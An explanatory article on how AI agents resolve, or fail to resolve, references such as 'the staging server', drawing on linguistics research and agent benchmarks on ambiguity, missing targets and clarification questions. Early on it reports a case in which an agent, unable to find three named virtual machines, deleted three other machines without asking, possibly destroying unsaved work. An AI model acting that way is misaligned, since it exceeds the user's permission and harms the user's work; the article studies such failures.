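# Unresolved references in AI agents and how agents should ask for clarification

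## What does it mean for an agent to fail to resolve a reference?

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text. Users usually tell it what to act on with a short name or description, such as "the staging server" or "the shirt I bought last week", and leave it to work out which server or shirt they mean. Linguists call such a name or description a *referring expression* and the thing the user has in mind the *referent*. The agent has no direct access to what the user has in mind, so it resolves the reference by settling on one of the *candidates*, the things in its environment that might be the referent. Reference failure occurs when the expression fits no candidate, when it fits several, or when the agent chooses a candidate the user did not mean.

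OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the safety document for its GPT-5.6 models, describes such a case. A user authorised the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software), which the card calls machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol looked for the names in one namespace (a section of a system where each name is unique) and did not find them. It then picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed their worktrees (folders of work in progress). Sol later acknowledged that this may have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

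The account is a few sentences long and comes from an automated monitor that OpenAI runs on its staff's use of the models. OpenAI does not say whether machines 1, 2 and 3 existed in another namespace, or why Sol chose the three that it did. The company gives the case as an example of a model going beyond what its user intended, and says the absolute rates of such behaviour remain low. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) discusses the case alongside developers' complaints of lost files. According to The Decoder, OpenAI traced some losses of that kind to a different cause, a mishandled directory variable.

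In the virtual machine case, the user gave three names, and a name is about as precise as a referring expression gets. The search found nothing, and Sol treated that as a reason to look for something similar when it could have reported back in one message.

### No match, several matches, wrong match

*No match* occurs, for example, when a user asks an agent to forward "the email from the dentist" and the mailbox contains no such email. The email may never have existed, it may have gone to the user's other account, or it may have come from the insurer and the user misremembers the sender. The search comes back empty in each case, so "no match" only means that the agent found no match where it looked.

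A reference has *several matches* when, for example, a user says "restart the staging server" and the company runs two. This is a failure only if the difference matters. If a user asks for "the logo file" and the folder holds two identical copies, either will do. In *Reference Identification and Reference Identification Failures*, a 1986 paper on how a computer might cope with imperfect descriptions, Goodman quotes the computational linguist Grosz making the same point about conversation, that more than one object may match and the ambiguity may be harmless for the purpose at hand.

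A *wrong match* is harder to detect. Suppose the user wants to return "the shirt I bought last week", and the order history shows exactly one shirt from last week. The agent files the return, but the user meant a different shirt, bought nine days ago, which still felt like last week. Since the search returned only one shirt, the agent sees no sign of a problem.

Goodman documents people failing to resolve references, using recordings in which an expert explained over the telephone how to assemble a toy water pump. The expert told the apprentice to put a red valve into "the open part of the main tube, the lower valve". The expert meant an outlet on the main tube, but the apprentice put the valve into a hole in the base of the pump and didn't notice the mistake because the valve went in. The expert then said that the part just fits loosely, which removed the apprentice's last reason for doubt,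 and the apprentice went on to force a spout onto the same wrong piece.

In the recordings, listeners also often repair faulty references successfully. When the expert spoke of "the little hole" on a part that had two little holes, the apprentice hesitated, worked out which one the expert must mean and attached the part correctly. Goodman concluded that a system that requires a perfect fit between description and object will fail on ordinary speech, and proposed a method for relaxing descriptions until they fit something. Competent listeners settle for the nearest match all the time, which makes the virtual machine case harder to judge. But the apprentice had good grounds for the repair, because the expert could hardly have meant anything else and a mistake with the plastic tubing would have taken a minute to fix. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the agent had comparable grounds for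 believing the user meant machines 5, 6 and 7.

### How the failure appears in different agents

Two broad types of agent run into these problems. A GUI agent operates a graphical user interface by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It has to turn "that button" into a position on the screen, and a click on the wrong button is still a valid click. A tool-using agent calls software functions and fills in their arguments, so it has to turn "the staging server" into an identifier that the function accepts. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Ask* that function calls leave little room for ambiguity, and they found that language models tended to make up an argument when the user had not supplied one. A made-up identifier will often produce an error message, but a real identifier for the wrong server will not.

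In addition to actions such as clicking or calling a function, some agents have an *ask action* that sends the user a message. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated iPhone where they could tap, type, swipe, or send a question in plain language and get a reply. A second language model played the user and was told to answer only what the agent asked. In an ordinary chat, an agent can ask by ending its turn with a question. An agent with no way to ask can only search further, guess or give up.

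### Two senses of "grounding"

Much of the research on this topic uses the word *grounding* in two senses, which are among the five that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) identify in the literature on minds and machines in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. *Referential grounding* connects words or other representations to things in the world, as "Paris" is connected to a city. The engineering term "GUI grounding" falls under this sense and means finding the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. Coelho Mollo and Millière pursue a more ambitious question, whether a language model's internal states have any meaning of their own. *Communicative grounding* is what two people do in conversation when they make sure they have understood each other.

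Coelho Mollo and Millière also explain why each affects the other. Two speakers can tie the same words to different things because they see or know different things, or categorize things differently. They then have to talk until they agree on what the words refer to. An agent might be excellent at finding staging servers and still delete the wrong one because nobody established which one the user meant.

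The conversational sense comes from psychology, and its standard statement is Clark and Brennan (1991), *Grounding in Communication*. On their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when one person has presented an utterance and the other has accepted it by giving some evidence of having understood. The two continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the *grounding criterion*. The criterion is stricter when more is at stake, so a request to delete a machine presumably requires much more evidence of understanding than small talk about a stranger's relatives.

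Clark and Brennan also argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just an absence of complaints, and that the useful kind of evidence depends on what they need to get right. For a telephone number, the listener repeats the digits. For an object, the listener points at it or describes it in different words, because repeating the original words would confirm only that the listener had heard them. For example, when one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", the other replies with a name in a questioning tone.

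The idea that reference is a joint effort goes back to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*. They argued against what they called the literary model, in which a speaker chooses a phrase that uniquely identifies the object and the listener simply decodes it. In their experiment, eight pairs of Stanford students worked with an opaque screen between partners, who each had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to talk the other, the matcher, through arranging the second set to match. Each pair did this six times, with a different order each time.

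Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and finished with "the ice skater". Matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. The error rate over the whole experiment was only 2%, but the 16 undergraduates had good reason to be careful, so this is weak evidence about casual conversation. The shortening is more useful. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain much of it by the descriptions that each pair had already agreed on, and they cite earlier work in which speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could reply.

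"The ice skater" would be of little use to someone who walked in during round six. A lot of what people type to agents relies on earlier conversation in the same way. Colleagues or family members shorten expressions like "the staging server" and "my usual restaurant" through repeated use, and the agent may have missed the conversations that established what they refer to.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that speakers and listeners try to minimise the work they do together. A rough description followed by a quick question often takes less work than a perfect description, so giving a rough one isn't careless. This strategy relies on the listener objecting when a description falls short. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's examples, the listener says "That's a toy not a dog" when the description doesn't fit, and "Which one?" when it fits too many things. These objections correspond closely to no match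 and several matches. A wrong match has no equivalent, because a listener who has confidently picked the wrong dog sees nothing to object to. Only the speaker can catch that error, and only if the listener shows which dog they picked.

Human listeners do not always speak up when they fail to resolve a reference, either. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that rejecting a description can offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent, and that it takes an extra turn, so people sometimes pretend to understand and hope the reference will become clear later.

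### What a person in the same room has

Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect how people establish understanding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them: the partners share a place, see each other, hear each other, receive words as they are produced, can both send signals at once, and have turns that stay in order. People typing to each other on terminals still receive words as they are produced and have turns that stay in order, but they lose the other four features and gain a written record they can reread.

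An agent that takes typed instructions is in roughly the same position as the typists. A colleague at the next desk who hears "that button" can see where the user is pointing, and can stop partway if the user winces. The agent has only the words, perhaps a screenshot, and any files or history the user has given it access to. The screenshot doesn't show which button the user is looking at, and the user may not see which candidate the agent has chosen until the agent has acted on it. The agent has some advantages over the colleague, such as searching thousands of records in seconds, but these help more with finding candidates than with choosing between them.

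In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) study a puzzle game where a human Helper sees the target pattern but not the available pieces, and an AI Worker sees the 24 pieces but not the target. The Helper might say "Place the pink spiral piece at the top left", which sounds specific enough to anyone looking at the target, but the Worker has two pink spirals. Because the Helper can't see that the description fits both, the Worker has to point this out and describe how they differ so that the Helper can say which one is right. In recorded games, Poelitz and colleagues observed that AI Workers often described their chosen piece vaguely, and sometimes just repeated the Helper's ambiguous words. By Clark and Brennan's standard, such a reply shows that the Worker received the message, but not which piece it chose.

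### Missing details, impossible tasks and permission

Reference failure is easy to confuse with other reasons for an agent to stop and talk to its user. The instruction "Delete the staging server tonight" illustrates the differences.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the staging server. If the account contains two staging servers, or none, the agent has a reference failure, and the user needs to say which machine they meant. If there is exactly one, but the user has not said whether to keep a backup, the instruction is missing a detail. No phrase in it refers to the backup decision, so the agent has nothing to resolve and the user has to add new information. If the server and the details are clear, but the agent's tools can only list and restart machines, the task is infeasible, and clarifying which server the user meant will not help. If everything is clear and possible, the agent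 should still request confirmation because deletion is irreversible. A confirmation request seeks approval for an action whose target the agent has already identified. OpenAI, for instance, gives its models a policy on confirming high-risk actions.

These problems overlap. A request to use a server that does not exist contains a failed reference and is also a task the agent cannot carry out. Which label fits better depends on whether the user had a real machine in mind. Permission also depends on reference. The user in the virtual machine case had given permission to delete machines 1, 2 and 3, but that permission did not cover their replacements. A confirmation request would have needed to name the machines the agent was about to delete, because a user thinking of machines 1, 2 and 3 would answer yes to "Shall I delete the three machines?"

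Many studies mix these cases. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 instructions that ten volunteers wrote for 100 software functions, and sorted the flawed ones by type. Of these, 56.0% lacked information, 17.3% contained errors such as a wrong password, 15.3% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% used expressions with several possible referents. An example of the last type is a request for the director of *The Matrix*, when there might be several films of that name. They describe such cases as subtler than missing information and harder to detect. The 11.3% is a weak guide to how common reference failures are, because a mistyped name that matches nothing would presumably count as an error. The volunteers were also writing on request for public functions such as weather and sports services, so they had little reason to mention their own invoices, servers or shirts.

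Mixing also affects how researchers score questions. One of the example instructions from Ning and colleagues is "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". "My usual restaurant" is a referring expression that the agent can resolve from past reservations, but the time and party size are missing details that only the user can supply. The scoring rewards questions about the time and party size and treats a question about the restaurant as unnecessary. An agent could therefore score very well on this instruction without asking what any expression refers to. Ning and colleagues also describe AppWorld-UL, a test set that covers underspecified instructions, infeasible tasks and seeking confirmation. Results on underspecified instructions only partly measure how agents handle references, and the extent depends on the mix of cases in each test.

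## How does an agent get from a phrase to an object?

Suppose a user tells an agent to "send Anna the latest contract". The agent's email function needs an address and a file identifier, and the instruction contains neither. To find them, the agent must identify the referring expressions, work out what any pronouns stand for, gather candidate people and files, compare them with the descriptions, and put the chosen address and file identifier into the function call. A language model may do much of this without visibly separate steps, but an error at any step can make it miss the right Anna or the right contract.

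Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) formalize the process in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*. An instruction contains mentions m₁ to mₖ. Each mention m has a candidate set C(m, S), which is everything in the environment S that is plausible given the instruction and the available records. The agent picks one candidate per mention, and the action is correct only if every pick is the one the user intended. If errors are independent, an agent that resolves each reference correctly 90% of the time would get both Anna and the contract right about 81% of the time.

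### Gathering the candidates

The phrases "Anna" and "the latest contract" go wrong in different ways. If the agent finds two Annas, it can tell that there is a problem. But almost any list of dated contracts has exactly one latest file, even if the right contract is missing, so the agent may not notice the error. "Latest" is also ambiguous, since someone may have fixed a typo last week in a contract from 2024.

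If the user had written "send her the latest one", the agent would first have to search the conversation for what "her" and "one" refer to. In a long session, the relevant message may have dropped out of the agent's context, or the user may have mentioned two women. Even after working out that "her" means Anna, the agent has only a name and still needs to determine which Anna the user means.

The agent then looks for people and files that fit. The right Anna may appear in the company directory but not in the user's contacts, and the contract may sit in another folder under the name "MSA v4 final". In the virtual machine case, the agent looked in one namespace and found nothing. Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend keeping every plausible candidate at this stage. They count a mention as ambiguous when its candidate set has more than one member, so if the search finds only the wrong Anna, the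 mention counts as clear.

Search tools often return only part of what they find. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 16 tasks in which a user asks for an irreversible action on a record, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The researchers varied how many records matched the request and what the search returned. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, the three newest Claude and GPT models they could get in October 2026. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead with the action.

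| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search results left out the second reservation, even the newest models cancelled the one they saw. Zhao and colleagues prove that this has little to do with the agent's ability. If every lookup returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, an agent will act before asking equally often in both cases. A more cautious agent will also ask more often when there is only one match. To act on one match and ask about two, an agent needs a search that lists or counts the matches.

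The count is more informative about the agents themselves, because they could have fetched the second record with one more call. The newest models fetched it every time, while most of the earlier agents fetched it in fewer than half of their runs. The prompt for these agents stated only their role. Adding a line telling them to do only what the user's words authorised cut the 54% to 9%, but also made them act less often when only one record matched.

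Logs from real coding sessions are consistent with the results for earlier agents. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined sessions in which tools returned long responses in chunks, and found no case of an agent requesting a second chunk. In a separate test on 500 programming tasks, they found that models could pick out the right file from anywhere in the first chunk, so success depended on whether that chunk included the file. The logs come from one piece of middleware, and results for the newest models in Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that the habit may be fading.

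### Comparing and binding

Once the agent has a list of candidates, it has to judge how well each one fits. Suresh Babu and Indukuri give each candidate a score from 0 to 1, which might draw on names, dates, owners and recent conversations. If one Anna emailed the user about the contract yesterday and the other last wrote in 2023, the agent has a decent reason to prefer the first. Agents sometimes choose for much weaker reasons. In *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a study of agents working with messy software functions, one agent chose John Hill as the recipient of a message because he came first in the contacts.

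Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers to test how often agents choose the wrong target. They ran the tasks with five models and six methods of tool use. No method ever picked the wrong tool, but the methods that acted without checking the target first acted on the wrong one in 24–26% of runs. The tasks deliberately contained confusable names and near-duplicates, so that figure doesn't estimate how often agents make this error in everyday use. Methods that checked the target first made no such errors but completed fewer tasks, because they stopped when a reference was unclear.

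One condition of such a check is that every required slot in the function call holds the right type of thing, such as a person as the recipient. This catches an agent that passes the bare word "Anna" to the email function, but it doesn't catch one that picks the wrong Anna, because both Annas are people. The agent can tell them apart only by comparing the candidates.

In the final step, the agent binds its choice to an identifier, but the environment may have changed since the agent read it. An agent that opens "the third file in the list" will get a different file if a colleague's upload has shifted the order. A permanent identifier will still point to the file the agent chose, but if the user asked for the latest contract and the colleague uploaded a newer one, the agent will open an outdated contract.

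### Two routes on a screen

A GUI agent can take one of two routes from a phrase to a control. On the coordinate route, a model processes a screenshot and outputs the position to click. On the accessibility route, the agent reads the *accessibility tree*, a structured list of controls that applications expose for screen readers and similar tools, and selects an entry from it. Each entry typically gives a control's role, name and state.

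The better route depends partly on the expression. *GoClick* (2026) lists common ways of referring to a control: by location ("the button at the top right"), by appearance ("the blue submit button"), by function ("the login field"), or by a combination of these. A tree often contains the name "Submit", but it may not record that the button is blue.

Either route can also miss the right candidate. A screenshot leaves out anything further down the page. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accessibility trees may have no entries for custom-drawn content and may not include items in a long list until the user scrolls to them. In one of the paper's recordings, an agent typed a value into a dialog in the image editor GIMP, but the tree did not show the value, so the agent took a screenshot to check.

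In the standard research task for the coordinate route, an agent takes an instruction (ins) and a screenshot (V) and returns a point p = (x, y). *MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this as p = Agent(ins, V). The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside the box that annotators drew around the target.

Suppose a screen has two "Delete" buttons, centred at (200, 300) and (200, 500), and the user says "click Delete". The model can output either position. If it averages them and outputs (200, 400), it hits neither button. A pair of coordinates can't express "two buttons fit" or "nothing fits". The scoring also favours a guess, because a model with no reason to prefer either button has a 50% chance of hitting the annotated box if it picks one and no chance if it declines. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) describes a second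 common format, in which the model outputs a box. This format has the same problem because the model still has to give a single box.

Benchmark designers handle ambiguous instructions in different ways. Wang and colleagues reviewed the instructions in *MMBench-GUI* by hand so that each one fits a single element. *WinDOM* (2026) allows instructions that fit several elements, but trains and judges its model against only one of them. A model could therefore score highly on either without ever recognising an ambiguous instruction or a missing target, and missing targets require a different kind of test.

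Some information about alternatives may still be recoverable. The region-consistency paper samples many answers to the same question from a model and uses their spread to gauge its confidence. If the answers split evenly between two "Delete" buttons, the agent would have a good reason to ask the user. But the paper uses the spread only to improve a single prediction, so the agent doesn't receive the alternatives.

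This limitation applies to the grounding step, and an agent as a whole may have other options. Many systems pair a general model that plans with a specialised model that finds things on the screen. The planner sends a phrase such as "the Delete button" and receives a point. Unless the planner examines the screenshot itself, it cannot detect a second Delete button.

### Wrong selections when the target exists

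Models also pick the wrong control when only one is correct. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 390 steps from recorded web tasks. Each step had a direct instruction that named the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one that located it by a neighbour, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". They showed each page in its original form and in three altered versions, one with a new visual style, one at 70% zoom and one with smaller text.

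On the original pages, relational instructions caused a large drop in accuracy:

| Model | Direct | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% |

The individual failures show where the process broke down. Told to click the "First Name" textbox, one model clicked the words "First Name" above the box. The paper calls this *text-matching bias*, where the model finds the words from the instruction and stops there. Given "Click on the button above 'May 17th 2023'", another model described a heart-shaped button that would save a cooking activity to the user's favourites, a goal that wasn't in the instruction. In a third case, the model correctly named "Interactions" as the link to the left of "Side effects" but clicked a link on the right, because it made an error when converting the words into a position.

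These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't count how often each type occurred. It does report that changing the visual style and the order of buttons turned a hit into a miss, or a miss into a hit, in 14.9% of cases. Average accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The researchers removed pages with duplicate targets, so the test measures wrong matches and provides little evidence about ambiguity. "The button above" might still fit several buttons on a busy page, and the researchers acknowledge that some edge cases may remain. GTA1's prompt allowed it to answer only with a point. UI-TARS-1.5 had an action for calling the user, but its score depended only on whether the click landed on the target. All three models are small and share a base model, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the leading commercial agents of late 2026.

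Finding the right object is harder on a phone full of someone's own messages, posts and playlists, because many of the items resemble each other. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), Park, Shim and Gong built simulated phone apps for ten fictional users and filled them with content that matched each user's interests. They wrote three tasks for each of ten apps, such as opening a post or playing a song. Each task came in four versions. The target was either an item that all users had or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either gave its visible label or described it indirectly. Across the ten users, this made 1,200 tasks, which they used to test six open models that worked from screenshots.

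The agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average, 59.3% when the instruction gave the label and 40.7% when it was indirect. Some indirect descriptions may have fitted more than one item, because the automatic review didn't guarantee that each had a unique target. Depending on the agent, only 16.7% to 25.8% of the task versions succeeded for all ten users. Success on individual steps was about 12 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that looked the same for everyone. Part of that gap may come from the type of step, since shared screens often require only tapping a menu button, while a personal feed requires choosing from a list.

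Park and colleagues then looked at failures where the agent selected a competing item. These were more common before the target had appeared on the screen than after, and more common overall when the target came from the user's own content. In one example, an agent looking for a Reddit post opened another with a similar title when it should have kept scrolling. It chose before it had seen all the candidates. In another, the right video was already visible, but the agent opened a different one from the same list. Both instructions gave the target's exact name, so an agent that accepts near matches can still choose the wrong item when the name is exact. The two examples don't show how often this happens.

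Training seems to help. The researchers rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for completing the user-specific steps across different users' phones, which raised its success rate from 55.1% to 64.5% on ten users it hadn't trained on. They call the result exploratory, partly because earlier results from those ten users had guided their choice of training tasks.

### Keeping candidates visible and rejecting bad targets

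Some newer tools change what the agent sees before it chooses an object. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and a Mac. The software combines the accessibility tree, text recognised in the screenshot and, where necessary, regions of the image into a ranked list of candidates. Each entry gives a short identifier, the candidate's role or text, its state and position, the actions it supports, and the source of the evidence. The agent selects a candidate, and the software then works out how to press or click it. Two "Delete" buttons can appear as separate entries, which gives the agent a chance to notice that both match the phrase.

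The list of elements has to be short enough for a model to read, but shortening it can remove the target. In a recorded Zoom session, opening the scheduling dialog and its date picker produced 468 elements. Tactile filters and ranks such elements, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can drop one that later matters. Tactile saves the full set separately, so a developer can check afterwards whether the target was never observed, filtered out, ranked too low, or selected correctly but clicked in the wrong way.

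With Tactile, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about 10 points where applications exposed useful accessibility data and under 6 where they didn't. Liu and colleagues didn't measure wrong selections separately, so some of the improvement may come from more reliable clicking.

The Hybrid Computer Use interface of Wang and colleagues adds a check just before each action. It gives every control a reference such as r12 and looks it up again when the agent tries to use it. If the control is missing, ambiguous or has been replaced, the interface rejects the action and sends no input. It doesn't redirect the click to a control with a similar name, the kind of substitution the agent made in the virtual machine case. For clicks by coordinate, the interface compares the current arrangement of windows with the last screenshot. If they differ, it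 blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. It also warns the agent when the list of open windows may be incomplete, and instructs it not to assume that a matching title is unique.

CUA Driver, an open-source interface that Wang and colleagues use as their baseline, has similar safeguards. Its developer, Cua, says in *How Cua Driver works* that every input call must name a particular window or the whole desktop, and that a malformed or ambiguous target fails before the driver sends anything. Cua's *FAQ* says that element numbers belong to one snapshot of one window and that each new snapshot replaces them. Cua's *Browser semantic snapshots* describes an output format that reports how many items it left out and how to get the rest. Zhao and colleagues' tests included a similar count, which the newest models followed up and many earlier agents ignored.

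On OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.4% with Hybrid Computer Use and 68.8% with CUA Driver. The comparison covers the whole interface, including faster ways of reading the screen and grouping actions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. In tests of an older model on simpler tasks, 88 of 10,783 calls to the desktop tools failed because the agent relied on outdated information.

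In both interfaces, "ambiguous" describes the technical target of an action, such as a reference that no longer identifies a single control. Neither check compares that target with what the user meant. If the agent reads "click Delete", sees two controls with that name, r12 and r15, and picks r12, the click goes through because r12 is a valid and unique reference, even if the user meant r15.

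## Can a model tell that a reference is ambiguous or matches nothing?

An interface can reject a click on a control that has disappeared, but only the model behind the agent can notice that the user's words fit two controls, or none. Noticing this is useful only if the model also goes ahead when a reference is clear. An agent that asked about everything would catch every ambiguous reference, but people wouldn't want to use it. A good test therefore measures both whether the model notices unclear references and whether it acts on clear ones, though not every study does this.

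### Ambiguity in text

The simplest case is a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", most readers take "he" to be Matthew. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving. In *CORRECT-DETECT*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave language models 962 clear and 968 ambiguous sentences like these, each with a question about who the pronoun referred to. The main tests used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and a smaller one used OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

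| Model and prompt | Right person in clear sentences | Ambiguity noticed in ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, question only | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1, may answer "Ambiguous" | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1, told to consider each person step by step | 42.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked if "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5.2% | 99.6% |
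| o3, may answer "Ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |

No prompt got a model to both recognize ambiguous sentences and interpret clear ones well. Allowing the answer "Ambiguous" barely affected Llama, but GPT-4o gave that answer so often that it named the right person in fewer than half of the clear sentences. The prompt about "the ambiguity here" implies that the sentence is ambiguous, and GPT-4o nearly always agreed.

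The comparison makes people look somewhat better than they should. They answered on a five-point scale, and "probably Matthew" counted as picking the right person in a clear sentence and as noticing the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. Most of the models' prompts offered only a name or "Ambiguous". The clear sentences also only lean towards one reading, so it is sometimes reasonable for a model to call one ambiguous. When Shore and colleagues required a "definitely", people picked the expected person only 51% of the time.

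All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better in at least one practical setting. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the latest Claude and GPT models nearly always acted when the search returned only one matching record, and never acted when it returned two. This shows that a model can hold back on ambiguous references and still act on clear ones. It doesn't show that the newest models would handle the sentences about Amanda, because two records in a list are easier to spot than two people a pronoun could stand for.

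A model that notices an ambiguous reference can ask which thing the user meant, hedge, or cover both possibilities. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B on 52 clear and 227 ambiguous short conversations in five languages. A clear conversation might mention a helicopter and a drum before the user asks "Why can it fly?" Drums can't fly, so "it" must be the helicopter. If the conversation also mentions an owl, "it" could be the helicopter or the owl. In ambiguous conversations, any of the three responses counted as correct.

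Every model got at least 90% of the clear conversations right. On the ambiguous ones, GPT-4o reached 81% in English, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13% in every language. Across all models and languages, 78% of responses gave an answer, either for one possible meaning or for both. GPT-4o asked a question in only 5% of its responses and Qwen3-32B in 8%. Covering both possibilities is a good way to answer "Why can it fly?", but an agent that doesn't know which of two staging servers to delete can't delete both. When the user added "Respond in simple language", the share of responses that gave an answer rose to 97%, so people who need simpler language would get fewer warnings that their question was unclear.

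Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama-3.1-8B with *direct preference optimization*, which shows a model pairs of responses and shifts it towards the better one in each pair. They used 1,388 pairs, all about flying. On ambiguous conversations about other properties, such as being sweet or able to swim, the model's correct responses rose from 13.5% to 96.5%, and 60% of its responses were now clarification questions. A question always counted as correct on these conversations, so a model that asked every time would have scored 100%. A little training can therefore make a model less likely to answer straight away, but the result doesn't show whether the trained model still answers when only one thing fits. Other training methods try to reward that directly.

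### When people let ambiguity pass

People don't ask about every ambiguous reference either. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded dialogues from a Minecraft building game. One player, the Architect, sees a target structure and tells another, the Builder, how to make it from coloured blocks. The dialogues contain 182 clarification questions, but none was about any of the 16 ambiguous references to things in the game world, such as "the red end" of a row with red blocks at both ends. Builders mostly asked about details the Architect had left out, such as "what color blocks?"

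Much of the ambiguity in the dialogues is harmless. When the Architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" refers to. Builders tended to act first and then ask "like that?", so the Architect could check the result. This works well when a misplaced block takes a second to remove, but it sometimes caused extra work. One Builder misunderstood "the previous one", was told "not the one you just placed", and had to redo the step. A language model given the same dialogue asked which of two places the Architect meant.

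Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five of the 16 references, DeepSeek-R1 8B about three, and Llama 2 13B about none. Llama 2 still asked 276 questions over the whole test, so asking many questions doesn't necessarily mean a model has noticed what is ambiguous. It asked relevant questions about three of the references when its prompt included an example of reasoning through an unclear instruction. However, the prompt also told the models that they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear. Only one person judged relevance, and Madge and colleagues didn't test whether the models' questions would have led to better buildings.

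### Targets that are not on the screen

Tests with screenshots mostly look at no match, by asking for a control that isn't there. OSWorld-G, a set of 564 instructions for desktop screens, contains 54 that a model should refuse and 510 that it can carry out. Kwak, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MEGA-GUI*, used it to test a separate check that runs before any click. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the screenshot and decides whether it contains a suitable place to carry out the instruction. They tried several prompts:

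| Prompt for the check | Impossible instructions refused | Valid instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Give reasons first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Give reasons, and say yes if there is even slight evidence that the instruction can work | 68.5% | 3.3% |
| Give reasons, with the screenshot at double size | 78.0% | 5.3% |

Without a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 38.9% of the impossible instructions, and several models trained for GUI grounding refused none. With the same prompt, doubling the screenshot's size raised correct refusals and lowered false alarms, which suggests that some errors came from poor visual perception. However, there were only 54 impossible instructions, so the gap between the best and worst rows is about five items.

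Kwak and colleagues chose the version with 3.3% false alarms because they didn't want to frustrate users. On OSWorld-G, that version makes about 37 correct refusals and 17 wrong ones. If only one in 100 instructions were impossible, it would correctly refuse about seven out of 1,000 and wrongly refuse about 33. Most of its refusals would then be mistakes, but an agent could still use such a check as a reason to scroll or look again.

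Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *VenusBench-GD*. They took valid instructions and changed the described type, text, position or appearance of the target until nothing on the screen matched. The resulting 900 instructions often sound plausible because the screen may contain something similar. Models are prompted to refuse infeasible tasks by returning the point [-1, -1]. The table compares refusals with accuracy on basic instructions whose target is visible.

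| Model | Visible targets found | Missing targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 83.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 79.1% | 25.6% |
| GTA1-32B | 78.9% | 0% |
| Holo1.5-72B | 85.2% | 0% |

A model's skill at finding targets is a poor predictor of whether it will report that one is missing. Of the 18 models built specifically for GUI work, 13 scored zero on refusal, including Holo1.5-72B, which found more of the basic targets than any other model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and one would expect this behavior from a model trained only on examples with something to click. Some of the zeros may also reflect formatting errors, because a refusal counted only if the model gave it exactly as instructed. The refusal score also doesn't measure how often a model refuses when the target is present.

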